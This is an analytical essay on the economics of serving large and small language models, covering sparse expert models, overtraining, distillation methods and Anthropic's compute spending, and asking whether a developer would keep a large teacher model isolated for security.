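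Suppose a model has 625 million parameters, half of them active, and experts divided at G = 4. Using Sarkar and colleagues' constants, raising the total to 5 billion while keeping the active number the same lowers the predicted loss by 0.13. Activating half of the 5 billion as well, which takes eight times the arithmetic per token, lowers it by another 0.07. In this case, the extra inactive parameters account for nearly two thirds of the improvement and add no arithmetic per token.

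Inactive parameters may help less as models get larger. Applied to a model that grows from 1 trillion to 8 trillion parameters with 500 billion active, the formula predicts that the inactive parameters deliver only about a third of the improvement. This is weak evidence about real models of that size, because it extrapolates a hundred times beyond the data, and Sarkar and colleagues warn that the experiments do not determine most of the constants individually. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a very large sparse model is nearly as good as a dense one.

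Older sparse models gained less from their extra parameters. Pope showed Patel results from a 2022 study in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters matched a dense model with 1.3 billion. He summed this up as needing 64 times the parameters to get the effect of a fourfold increase. Developers have since moved to smaller and more numerous experts. In Sarkar and colleagues' runs, dividing the experts more finely improved the loss up to a granularity of G = 4. Beyond that, the loss levelled off or got slightly worse.

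For a fixed amount of training arithmetic, the fitted formula predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest model in the tested range, with about 98.5 per cent of its parameters inactive. But Sarkar and colleagues calculated that four servers of NVIDIA B200 chips could not finish the planned training in five days if more than 96 per cent of the parameters were inactive, because the machines delivered too little useful arithmetic. The best model for that cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest model.

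### Cheap to serve and small are different things

Moonshot and the French company Mistral publish both counts for their models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 5.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 100% |

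The figures for Large 4 come from Mistral (2026). Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reported that Mistral's documentation gave 49 billion active parameters when the company released a preview on 6 October. Moonshot's previous large model was sparser than K3 in this sense, with 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) describes a sparse model, and LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* describes a dense one of nearly the same size. Medium 3.5 needs about 20 times as much arithmetic per token as Small 4, but at the same number of bits per weight, a thief would have to copy almost as much data to steal Small 4.

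A very large sparse model can also fit on surprisingly little hardware. Lautier writes in *Mistral Large 4* that the 4-bit version of Large 4 takes up about 610 GB and that Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 chips to run it, which together hold the complete model.

### Nesov's claim about total size

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasting, argues that once scale-up systems are big enough, a sparse model's total parameter count should barely affect its cost per token. He assumes ideal conditions and holds everything else constant, including active parameters and KV cache size per token.

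A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a system has H bytes of memory, the weights take up W, and the owner fills the rest with KV caches of K bytes per request. Each step reads the whole memory once, which takes H ÷ M, where M is the memory bandwidth, however the space is divided. The number of requests is (H − W) ÷ K, so

cost per token = price of the system per second × (H ÷ M) × K ÷ (H − W)

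The weights affect the cost only by taking space away from the caches. On eight H100 servers, with 5,120 GB of memory in total, tokens from the sparse 4-trillion-parameter model cost about four times as much as tokens from a dense model with the same number of active parameters, 500 billion. On a single system with 20,000 GB, they cost only 22 per cent more. Nesov estimated that a model with more than 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits might be about twice as expensive to serve on smaller racks as on larger ones, and nowhere near ten times as expensive.

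The calculation depends on having enough customers to fill the memory, which in this example means over 4,500 simultaneous requests on the larger system. Speed must be limited by how fast the chips read memory, not by traffic between them. Experts must also share the work fairly evenly, or most chips will wait for the busiest. Sarkar and colleagues' results suggest that these problems occur in practice, although they studied training on four separate servers, where the links are much slower than in a rack.

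A fair test would compare two models with the same active parameters and cache design but very different total parameter counts, on the same fully loaded large system. Nesov would be wrong if the larger model cost much more per token at the same speed, after allowing for the memory its weights occupied. SemiAnalysis publishes measurements of tokens per dollar for Kimi K3 and other models on various chips, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of total size.

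Prices provide only a rough check on serving costs. Mistral (2025) reports that Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Verdent's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) lists it at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, while Large 4 costs $0.70 and $2.10. Both prices rose by 40 per cent, active parameters by 27 per cent and total parameters by 56 per cent, so price could be following either parameter count. Kimi K3 shows how little prices can reveal about costs, because its output tokens are priced at seven times Large 4's although it has only twice the active parameters and 2.7 times the total.

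### What this means for sealing

Developers can cut serving costs with sparsity instead of distillation. The first premise of the case for sealing is that large models cost much more to serve than small ones. This is true for dense models, and for sparse models with few customers or too little fast memory. If Nesov is right, it is mostly false for a popular sparse model on a big enough system. The developer could then sell the large model's answers for little more than those of a smaller model with the same number of active parameters, and would lose money by sealing the large one.

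Distillation can still save more, because a student can have fewer active parameters and a smaller cache than its teacher and can run on less hardware. The lower hardware requirement matters for a product that doesn't get thousands of simultaneous requests. A developer can also combine the two methods by distilling the largest model into a smaller sparse one, which would keep the largest model's weights off the serving machines.

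Serving the largest model puts all its weights on every serving system. Spreading the experts over 64 chips offers little protection, because the chips work as one machine and an attacker who controls its software can probably read the weights on all of them. If the developer splits the layers between racks, an attacker needs to reach every rack in the group, but these racks usually share a building, staff and software.

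A sparse model's size makes its weights slower to steal. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would occupy at least 1.4 TB, which would take about 130 days to send at one megabit per second, the rate the SL5 draft uses as an illustration. A dense model with the same 104 billion active parameters would take about five days. But a serving system needs a higher limit than that. At 128,000 tokens per second, the answers alone come to about four megabits per second, so the developer would have to allow far more outgoing data than an isolated teacher needs.

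## Training a smaller model to replace a larger one

A sparse model still keeps all its weights on the serving machines. To store fewer weights there, a developer needs a smaller model that customers will accept in place of the larger one. The developer can train the smaller model on far more text than usual, train it with the larger model's help, or do both. Only the second method requires a larger model to exist.

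### Overtraining

A developer with a fixed training budget can train a bigger model or use more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a given amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained that way.

The rule ignores what happens once customers arrive. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of serving:

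lifetime compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × served tokens

Served tokens are all the tokens the model reads and writes for customers during its life. Serving takes two operations per parameter for each token, as in the formula for decode. Training takes six, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter.

To compare models of equal quality, Sardana and colleagues used the formula that Hoffmann's group had fitted for the loss, or prediction error:

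loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.336 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.283

Adding parameters or training tokens lowers a model's loss, so a smaller model can match a larger one if it trains on more text.

Suppose customers will use 5 trillion tokens, and the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla rule. Sardana and colleagues calculated the first two rows of the table below, and the last two come from applying the same formulas to smaller models. All four models have the same predicted loss. Compute is in units of 10²³ operations.

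| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Serving compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 billion | 8.3 trillion | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 billion | 41 trillion | 14.9 | 0.6 | 15.5 |

The 16.4-billion-parameter model has the lowest total cost, 16 per cent below the largest model's. It costs 15 per cent more to train but 45 per cent less to serve. If twice as many tokens are served, the cheapest size drops to 13.6 billion parameters and the saving rises to 28 per cent.

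Counting only operations understates the benefit of a smaller model when serving uses chips inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues also estimated costs in dollars, assuming that chips reach 50 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed in training but only 1 per cent when generating answers. Under those assumptions, the cheapest model for the same 5 trillion tokens had 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, which cut the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. But 1 per cent is very low for a busy service. If chips instead reach the 17 per cent that Erdil estimated for Llama 3 70B, and everything else is unchanged, the 16.4-billion-parameter model saves only about 15 per cent.

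Overtraining can therefore roughly halve a model's size with little extra training compute, but it can't make a model good enough to replace one ten times as large. By the formula in the example, a model with fewer than 2.9 billion parameters would never match the 30-billion-parameter one, however long it trained.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter to see how long more text keeps improving a model. The loss kept falling across the whole range, though they trained only the smallest model on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that formulas fitted to ordinary training runs overestimate the gains from very long ones, so the estimates in the last rows of the table are probably optimistic.

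Developers trained models on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Erdil (2024) pointed out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that Meta also greatly increased training compute between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B without making the model larger.

A small model can be overtrained without a larger model as its teacher. A developer can serve small models for purely commercial reasons and never build a larger one, in which case it has no larger model to seal and its best weights are on every serving machine. So evidence that developers prefer to serve small models doesn't show that they already have a larger model to use as a teacher.

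### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation began as an answer to a serving problem. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, who developed it with Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals, described its origin in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. Google could train about 50 image-recognition models, each specializing in a group of categories such as mammals or indoor scenes. Together they did much better than one general model, but running all 50 for every request was impractical, so the researchers trained a single model to imitate the whole set. Dean said the teacher, the model being imitated, is now often one much larger model.

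The simplest method is to train the student on text that the teacher has written. Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, used Llama 3.1 405B to teach the 8B and 70B models of the same family:

1. For each type of task, they wrote a long prompt that drew better answers from the teacher, for example by telling it to reason step by step.
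2. They ran the teacher on a set of training questions and extracted its answers.
3. They trained the student to give those answers in response to a short, plain prompt.

The students learned to answer directly, without the long instructions and written reasoning the teacher had needed, so they used fewer tokens as well as fewer parameters. On some datasets, they matched or beat the 405B model's zero-shot accuracy, its score without worked examples in the prompt. Each student had trained on the kind of task in the test, so these results don't mean the students had become as capable as the teacher in general.

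A developer can also train the student on the teacher's reasoning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* offers this to business customers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the student. The student trains on the teacher's final answers and the "raw thoughts" that led to them.

Text shows only the token that the teacher chose at each point. A student can learn more from the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible tokens. In its basic form, the loss for one token is

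distillation loss = −Σ T(a) × log S(a)

where the sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary, and T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and a third city 2 per cent, while the student gives them 60, 30 and 10. Ordinary training on the correct word has a loss of −log 0.6, or 0.51, and rewards only a higher probability for Canberra. The distillation loss, which uses all three of the teacher's probabilities, is 0.60 and falls to a minimum of 0.38 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The difference of about 0.22 is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Reducing it also teaches the student that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than the third city.

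Developers can mix the distillation loss with the ordinary one. They can also divide the teacher's and student's raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 gives unlikely tokens more influence. Dean said that a small model benefits more from going over the same data many times when it learns from a larger model's scores than when it learns from the correct words alone.

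Both methods have a weakness if the student trains only on text that somebody else wrote. When it later writes its own answer and makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text it has never seen, and further mistakes follow. On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own writing. The student answers a question, and the teacher reads the answer and gives its probabilities for every next token along the way. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual loss, which, for one answer, is

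on-policy loss = sum over its tokens of Σ S(a) × log(S(a) ÷ T(a))

This is again a KL divergence, but with teacher and student swapped. It penalises the student heavily for putting probability on tokens to which the teacher assigns little, and only lightly for missing some of the teacher's alternatives. A small student can then concentrate on one good way of answering instead of spreading its probability over several.

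In practice, training often scores only the token the student wrote at each step. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward of log(T ÷ S) for that token, where T and S are the probabilities the teacher and student gave it. If the student gave it 50 per cent and the teacher only 5, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher instead gave it 80 per cent, the reward is +0.47. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for the whole answer.

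The three methods need different access to the teacher.

| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher | When the teacher has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's text | Its answers, and perhaps its reasoning | Once, before the student trains |
| Matching probabilities on fixed text | Its probabilities at every position in the training text | Once, if the developer stores the results |
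| On-policy distillation | Its probabilities on text the student has just written | Repeatedly, throughout the student's training |

Training a student to match its teacher's probabilities, on fixed text or on-policy, normally requires both models to split text into the same tokens. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) explicitly assumes this. Training on text alone doesn't require the models to share a tokenizer.

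A developer could run a sealed teacher once, check the resulting text or stored probabilities, and move them to the machines where the student trains. On-policy distillation makes it harder to isolate the teacher, because the student must either train beside it or keep exchanging data with it.

Some on-policy methods don't need a larger model. *When to Follow the Teacher* describes self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has extra information about the question. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared self-distillation with guidance from a larger model. For a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest on the study's measure of useful guidance in BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Self-distillation scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many school and university subjects.

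### When a teacher beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), an Apple-led study, provides the most systematic evidence on whether a teacher is worth having. The researchers trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the student's size and training with a fixed teacher in one set of experiments, and varied the teacher with a fixed student in another. They used only the probability-matching loss, with no mixing and a temperature of 1, after finding that this worked about as well as any other setting.

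They then fitted a formula that predicted the student's loss to within about 1 per cent:

student's loss = L + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

L is the teacher's own loss, N the student's parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on with the teacher. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L^(−c) × (1 + (L ÷ (d × M))^(1/f))^(−k × f)

M is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and c, d, f and k are further constants. The formula does not include the teacher's size, and in the experiments, large and small teachers with equal losses were equally useful.

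In this formula, a better teacher lowers L, which helps the student, but raises g, because a weak student struggles to imitate a strong teacher. Past some point, the rise in g outweighs the drop in L, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and Busbridge and colleagues saw it in their experiments as well as in the fitted curve. A developer with an exceptionally strong sealed model might therefore have to distil it in stages, first into a mid-sized model and then into the small one it serves.

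Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation makes better use of compute than ordinary training under two conditions:

- The student's training budget stays below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Beyond it, ordinary training catches up and can overtake distillation.
- The teacher already exists, or the developer has other uses for it besides training this one student.

The budget condition means that distillation and overtraining partly replace each other. A small model that has already trained on an enormous amount of text has less to gain from a teacher during that stage. The threshold depends on the student, the teacher and the data, so the study doesn't show whether a particular commercial model has passed it.

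Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has no teacher and wants only one small model, it should train that model directly. Training a teacher becomes worthwhile if it will teach a family of students or if the developer will also serve it to customers. Sealing the teacher rules out serving it, so its other uses have to justify its cost. The formula also implies that when the developer pays for both training the teacher and running it for one student, the best teacher grows only slightly larger than the student, even as the budget increases. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to build a very large model just to teach a smaller one.

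These results cover only the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A teacher may be useful for other reasons in later training on reasoning and tool use. The models were also small by commercial standards. Results elsewhere are mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite several model families, including Google's Gemma and Gemini, in which distillation at this stage produced better models than ordinary training, but also a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which it produced worse ones.

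### How the Qwen developers taught their small models

Alibaba used distillation after that early stage to make six smaller models in its Qwen3 family, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Five were dense, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and one was sparse, with 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The teachers were a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 235 billion, 22 billion of them active.

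Alibaba's process, which it called strong-to-weak distillation, had two phases. In the first, the small models trained on the teachers' answers, some with lengthy reasoning and some without. This gave them basic reasoning skills and taught them to switch between the two styles. In the second, each small model wrote its own answers, and training brought its token probabilities closer to a teacher's.

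It makes sense for the student to imitate finished answers first, because the teacher's detailed corrections to the student's own writing are of little use until the student can produce a sensible argument.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for a later family that also handles images. Training also included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. An early version of the family's largest model attempted each question involving images 16 times, and the developers dropped any question it never got right. The large model thus helped select the training problems as well as teaching the students directly. Reinforcement learning can also take a student beyond what it copied, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have written them.

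Some newer methods use additional models. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* describes using several specialised teachers and sending each question to the one for its subject. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tests the ExOPD method, one version of which also uses a copy of the teacher from before its reinforcement learning. A sealed site that used these methods would have to hold several sets of valuable weights.

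### What students keep and what they lose

A student model can keep nearly all of its teacher's ability on a narrow task. In Together AI's recent *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, the 27-billion-parameter student had been answering in Thai when users asked for Lao. After distillation, it reached 93 per cent of the teacher's score in Lao translation without losing its Thai. Together AI sells the training service it used, so it had reason to choose a task that would go well. Still, many businesses need a model for one repetitive job, and a student of this kind may be all they would buy.

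The evidence on broad ability is less direct. Dean said that distillation can bring a small model "very close to your largest model performance". He added that, for several generations, Google's smaller Flash model had matched or substantially outperformed the previous generation's larger Pro model. The leaders of the Gemini project make the same observation in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

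If this pattern holds, customers who can buy only the student are about one generation behind. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because each new Flash also benefits from better data and methods. It also doesn't measure how far Flash trails the current Pro, the model that sealing would take away.

Dean also said that catching up with last year's best model doesn't satisfy everyone, because people give models harder work as the models improve. He now asks for far more complicated programming than he did a year earlier. Google therefore wants to offer both a cheap, fast model and a larger one for deep reasoning and difficult mathematics.

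A student model is most likely to fall short on hard problems and long tasks. Erdil suggested in 2024 that smaller models could lose coherence over long texts or miss the complex patterns that difficult problems require. If so, they would gain less from thinking longer, even if they did better when the budget was small. He raised this only as a possibility and had no measurements of it.

A small loss of quality can matter more in agent work, where a model carries out a long series of actions by itself. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and the student 99 per cent, and that any mistake ruins the job. Over 10 steps, the teacher succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the student 90 per cent. Over 100 steps, the teacher succeeds 61 per cent of the time and the student 37 per cent. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the gap may be narrower, but a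 student that looks nearly as good as the teacher on short questions may still be much worse at long jobs.

On-policy distillation should help here, because it trains students to continue from their own mistakes. However, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the teacher's guidance becomes less faithful further along the student's answer. Presumably, the teacher is then judging a line of reasoning that it would never have started. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise warns that developers must check whether a teacher's scores are reliable on text the student has written.

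Published experiments with these methods provide little evidence about the models that a large company would serve. Learning beyond Teacher used students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and mainly tested mathematics, while Unmasking On-Policy Distillation used students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Neither paper can show whether a student with hundreds of billions of parameters could do a day-long programming job in place of its teacher.

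### Suleyman's dead end

Companies that rely on distillation are taking a shortcut that often leads to a dead end, according to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge," he said, as reported by Semafor. Semafor's reporter also argued that outsiders can't know what a leading developer prioritised in its training data, so a model built on that developer's outputs may do well on specific tasks but eventually fall behind on general ones.

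Both points are about learning from another company's model. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says that the company trained its first reasoning model "without distillation from third-party models", and gives quality, known origins and control as the reasons. A developer that distils its own sealed model knows what data that teacher was trained on and can give the student the same data. It can also train the student to match the teacher's full output probabilities, then continue with reinforcement learning. A company that only copies another's model will struggle to overtake that company, but this limit doesn't matter to a developer distilling its own sealed model, because the student doesn't need to overtake the teacher.

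Microsoft's results show that a company can do without outside teachers, but they don't show that teachers are useless. Its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, has 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) found that the model's published benchmarks put it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model. In Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, Suleyman compared Microsoft's position with the state of the art a few months earlier.

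He later went further, telling staff on 15 October 2026 that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The evidence is Microsoft's own private testing. Even if the claim is right, it compares two companies' base models, so it doesn't show whether a student model can replace its teacher.

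Dean's position is nearly the opposite of Suleyman's. He said that to get a highly capable model of modest size, "you have to have the frontier model in order to then distill it". Google's repeated success with Flash is good evidence that distilling a company's own models doesn't halt its progress, but weaker evidence that a teacher model is necessary, since overtraining also produces capable small models.

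Microsoft's MAI-Code-1-Flash, a programming model with 5 billion parameters, may be a counterexample. Microsoft says it is comparable to Anthropic's small Haiku model and cheaper to run. Microsoft's *Building a hill-climbing machine* says that the whole family involved "zero distillation", which taken literally means that the small model had no teacher. But elsewhere Microsoft mentions only third-party models, so its own larger models may have helped.

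The interviewers also asked Dean whether Google was holding back a model from its largest tier, Ultra, and distilling from it. He replied that some of Google's internal models were "not necessarily meant to be released or served", and that the company could distil from its Pro models as well. This comes close to describing a teacher model that Google doesn't serve. He didn't mention security or say where Google keeps those models or who can use them.

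## What a lab earns by moving traffic to a smaller model

A developer with both a large model and a capable student model must decide how many accelerators to give each. An accelerator costs the same to rent whichever model runs on it, so the choice depends on how much the developer earns from each model per accelerator-hour.

### Revenue per accelerator-hour

The calculation needs only the price of a token and the number of tokens that one accelerator produces in an hour:

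revenue per accelerator-hour = price per token × tokens per accelerator-hour

The two dense models from the earlier example had 400 billion and 4 trillion parameters. At 300 simultaneous requests, the smaller one produced about 2.5 million tokens per hour on each chip and the larger one about 357,000. Suppose the developer charges $4 per million tokens for the smaller model and $8 for the larger.

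The second pair in the table comes from the comparison on a single system with 20,000 GB of fast memory, where a sparse model with 4 trillion parameters cost 22 per cent more per token than a dense model with the same 500 billion active parameters. To keep the figures comparable, the smaller, dense model is also assumed to produce 2.5 million tokens per hour on each chip.

| | Smaller dense, H100 servers | Larger dense, H100 servers | Smaller dense, one large system | Larger sparse, one large system |
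|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $4 | $8 | $4 | $8 |
| Tokens per accelerator-hour | 2.5 million | 357,000 | 2.5 million | 2.05 million |
| Revenue per accelerator-hour | $10 | $2.86 | $10 | $16.40 |

On the H100 servers, the larger model earns less than a third as much as the smaller one, despite its higher price. On the large system, it earns 64 per cent more. The larger model earns more when its higher price outweighs its lower output, which requires more than seven times the smaller model's price on the H100 servers but only 1.22 times on the large system.

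At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, even the larger dense model makes a profit of 86 cents per chip-hour, so a developer that could rent unlimited chips would serve both models. If there are no more chips to rent, each hour a chip spends on the larger model has an opportunity cost of $10, which is what the smaller model would have earned. Counted this way, a million tokens from the larger model cost $28 instead of $5.60.

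But the developer collects that $10 only if customers are waiting to buy the extra tokens. Suppose it moves everyone from the larger model to the smaller, they use as many tokens as before, and nobody else wants the freed chips. Its revenue then halves and some of its hardware sits idle. The incentive to move traffic to smaller models therefore depends on how scarce accelerators are.

Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of a token, so it earns at least as much per accelerator-hour as the standard mode if each accelerator produces at least half as many tokens.

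### How scarce accelerators are

In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated trends in global inference capacity and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster. Supply was also growing quickly. In other work that year, Epoch AI estimated that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had been growing 4.1-fold per year and that computing capacity was doubling every seven months.

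A large sparse model needs a lot of high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Epoch AI found that this memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor, limited chip production in 2025, while the processors did not. It estimated in December 2025 that memory made up half of the $6,400 cost of producing an NVIDIA B200, and in May 2026 that memory had reached nearly two thirds of component costs across AI chips. Memory costs affect rents less than these shares suggest, because chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, far more than their components cost.

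In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the outages were driving some business customers to competitors.

A developer can ration scarce chips without changing the model. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, described raising prices as the first or only available option. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* thought that AI companies preferred to limit each customer's usage so that everyone got some access. Another option is to have the same model write less. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting of its Claude models to medium. This setting affects how many tokens a model uses on a task. Boris Cherny, who leads the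 company's programming tool Claude Code, said Anthropic made the change because users found that Claude used too many tokens. Some users and competitors suspected a lack of computing power, but Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand.

Whatever Anthropic's reason for lowering effort, doing so saves accelerator time while leaving the same weights on the serving machines. This weakens the second premise of the case for sealing, that developers prefer to serve smaller models, because a developer short of accelerator time doesn't have to switch to one.

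### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as US companies must before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates the company's serving costs from those figures. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, so it kept 85 per cent of its revenue after serving costs, up from 12 per cent a year earlier. Subtracting marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude lowers the 2026 figure to 66 per cent.

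Serving used to cost much more relative to revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), which relays a report by The Information, puts the company's 2024 gross margin, the share of revenue left after server costs, at minus 94 per cent, meaning that Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for each dollar customers paid. At the time of the report, it hoped to reach 77 per cent by 2028. If the two sources measure margins in roughly the same way, it passed that target two years early.

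At an 85 per cent margin, a developer can easily afford to serve a larger model. If that model needs twice the accelerator time for each dollar of revenue, the direct cost rises from 15 cents to 30, leaving 70. But if other customers are waiting and would pay at the same rate as existing ones, the extra accelerator time could have earned another dollar on the smaller model. High margins therefore make large models more affordable, but during a shortage they also increase the revenue a developer gives up by serving them.

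*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports on an amended filing that covers the third quarter. In the filing, Anthropic said it had consistently operated in conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute". It buys most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and, when demand exceeds supply, rents more at short notice for a higher price. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that quarter and named this spending as one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss.

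The table shows how this affected revenue per dollar of compute. Third-quarter compute is the nine-month total of $18.81 billion in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) minus the first-half figure.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion |
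| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.50 | $1.82 | $1.72 |

By this calculation, about half of the third quarter's compute spending went to short-term capacity. A company paying a premium for that much hardware has a strong reason to use less of it per customer.

However, Anthropic also uses its accelerators for its own work. Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2026 at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went to training, research and internal use, while at most 27 per cent of compute served paying customers. Anthropic treats its accelerators as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them. If a smaller model frees some chips, the company may well give them to researchers, in which case the chips would earn no immediate revenue. Each dollar spent on serving brings in almost seven, yet Anthropic gives most of its compute to research,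 which suggests that it values research time highly too.

These accounts combine all of Anthropic's models, so they can't show whether an accelerator earns more running the large Fable model or the cheaper Opus.

The shortage may also end. Revenue growth slowed to 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after revenue had grown almost two and a half times from the first quarter to the second. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. Meanwhile, the amended filing lists commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile reported that $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year of September 2026, compared with a current rate of about $39 billion a year.

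Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. If hardware arrives faster than demand grows, serving a large model on an otherwise idle machine will cost little more than the electricity, and the developer will want to sell whatever customers will pay for. Anthropic warns investors that new hardware may arrive ahead of the revenue it is meant to support.

### Paying for a finished task

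Customers care about finished work, so a low price per token can be misleading:

cost per task = average number of attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

If a model succeeds with probability p, and the customer notices every failure and tries again, the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ p. Suppose the smaller model costs $4 per million tokens and the larger one costs $8. On a difficult programming job, the smaller model uses 500,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, so the finished job costs $8 on average. The larger model uses 300,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds three quarters of the time, so the same job costs $3.20 on average. On an easy job, where both models succeed on the first attempt, the smaller model is cheaper. It uses 20,000 tokens and costs 8 cents, while the larger one uses 15,000 tokens and costs 12 cents.

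The cheapest model for the customer may still be bad for the developer. On the H100 servers from the example, the difficult job takes 0.8 accelerator-hours with the smaller model and 1.12 with the larger. With the larger model, the developer uses 40 per cent more accelerator time and receives less than half the money. It could raise that model's price to $20 per million tokens before the job cost as much as with the smaller one, but it would still earn only $7.14 per accelerator-hour. On the single large system, the larger sparse model finishes the job in about 0.2 accelerator-hours. Both sides can then gain from using it, and a developer short of chips would have a reason to move difficult work *to* the larger model.

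Anthropic's advice to customers fits this pattern. The blogger thezvi, reviewing Fable 5.2, reports that the company recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks. Customers can raise the effort for harder tasks, but anyone considering the maximum should probably switch to a bigger model. A smaller model that reasons at great length may be worse value than a larger one that needs less reasoning.

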